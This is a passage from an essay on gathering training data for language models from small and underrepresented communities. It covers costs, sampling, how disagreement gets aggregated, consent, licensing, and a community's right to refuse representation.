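Aya has 204,114 pairs across 65 languages, an average of about 3,140 per language. Each language had about 25 annotators on average, and the average annotator contributed on five days. That makes about 124 days of work per language, at 25 pairs a day. Singh and colleagues relied on unpaid volunteers and don't say how many hours an active day involved. If it was a full eight hours and a developer paid the £9 an hour that PRISM's participants received, wages would come to about £8,900 per language. At 25 pairs a day, one person could write as many pairs as Aya has for Kurdish in about three days.

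A survey could produce more training data from fewer hours. With PLURAL's method, 100 interviews would yield up to 20,500 examples, although a language model would write the examples. If each interview took an hour, the participants' wages would total £900.

Neither figure includes equipment, checking, software or staff. For the Ankave, a team would also need to pay for travel and interpreters and find people who could write the language or dictate to someone who could. A company that trains large models could afford even several times £8,900. The harder problems are finding people who want to take part and a developer who will use what they provide.

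### Who speaks for the community

When one person writes all the examples in a language, a model may learn that person's habits as if all speakers shared them. A larger group doesn't solve this if its members are self-selected. A random sample of 205 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for how Sri Lankans who volunteer for an online survey may differ from other Sri Lankans.

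Small peoples have an advantage here because researchers can interview a large part of the population. A random sample of 300 from a people with 1,000 adults would have a margin of error of just under five percentage points. A dataset with only a few contributors can still be useful if developers describe it as the views of those contributors.

Even with a perfect sample, the way a project combines answers may hide disagreement. The Sri Lankan project's majority rule would drop a value that every Tamil speaker held but few others shared. The training data and test questions also leave out Tamil, although Tamil speakers took part in the survey.

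Developers can record disagreement instead of settling it. Five Indonesians answered each of the PlurVA questions from Indonesia, and 72 of the 366 questions ended in a tie for the most popular answer. When Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained on all five votes instead of the majority's answer, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.9%. PLURAL also keeps each respondent's answers separate, so a developer could train on the views of women or older people in a country, though with only 100 respondents per country, many groups would be very small.

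Contributors may also hide their own views. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that annotators under pressure tend to give the answers they think their employer expects. Paying annotators for their time instead of for accepted answers might reduce this, and so might letting the community write the questions.

### Consent, control and refusal

Agreeing to one use of data doesn't mean agreeing to every later use. Kirk and colleagues asked the returning PRISM participants for new consent before linking their new answers to their earlier ones. The people whose survey answers went into PLURAL spoke to interviewers between 2017 and 2022, and few of them can have expected a language model to use their answers to advise strangers. Removing names protects individuals, but it doesn't settle whether a community wants its customs in a commercial product.

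Contributors often have little control over the result. Peter and Devlin discuss "participation-washing", in which a company appears inclusive while using cheap or free labour and giving contributors no real influence. They also describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic later adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

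Open licences have a similar drawback. Anyone may use the Aya data, including commercially, which helps small research groups but gives the volunteers no say over who uses it. Te Hiku Media instead licenses its data for purposes that benefit Māori, and it turned down a company that offered to pay for recordings. This protects the community's interests but makes the large commercial models most people use less likely to learn from the data. A community could compromise by keeping its material in a separate adapter or in a collection of documents that a model can search. Either would be much easier to withdraw than text already used in pretraining.

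Some people may not want a model to represent them at all. When PRISM's participants rated how important it was that a model reflect their values, the average was 54 out of 100, with wide disagreement. If a whole community refuses, developers can still train on what outsiders have written about it, so refusing may leave it with a worse portrayal than taking part would. That risk is a reason to limit how the model imitates the community rather than to override the community's refusal. A developer could have the model report what outsiders have written, name them as the source, and decline to speak as a member of the community.

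The Sentinelese have refused contact, and outsiders could infect them with diseases to which they have little immunity. Nobody should try to collect data from them. If someone asks a model for the Sentinelese view of marriage, it should answer that outsiders don't know it.
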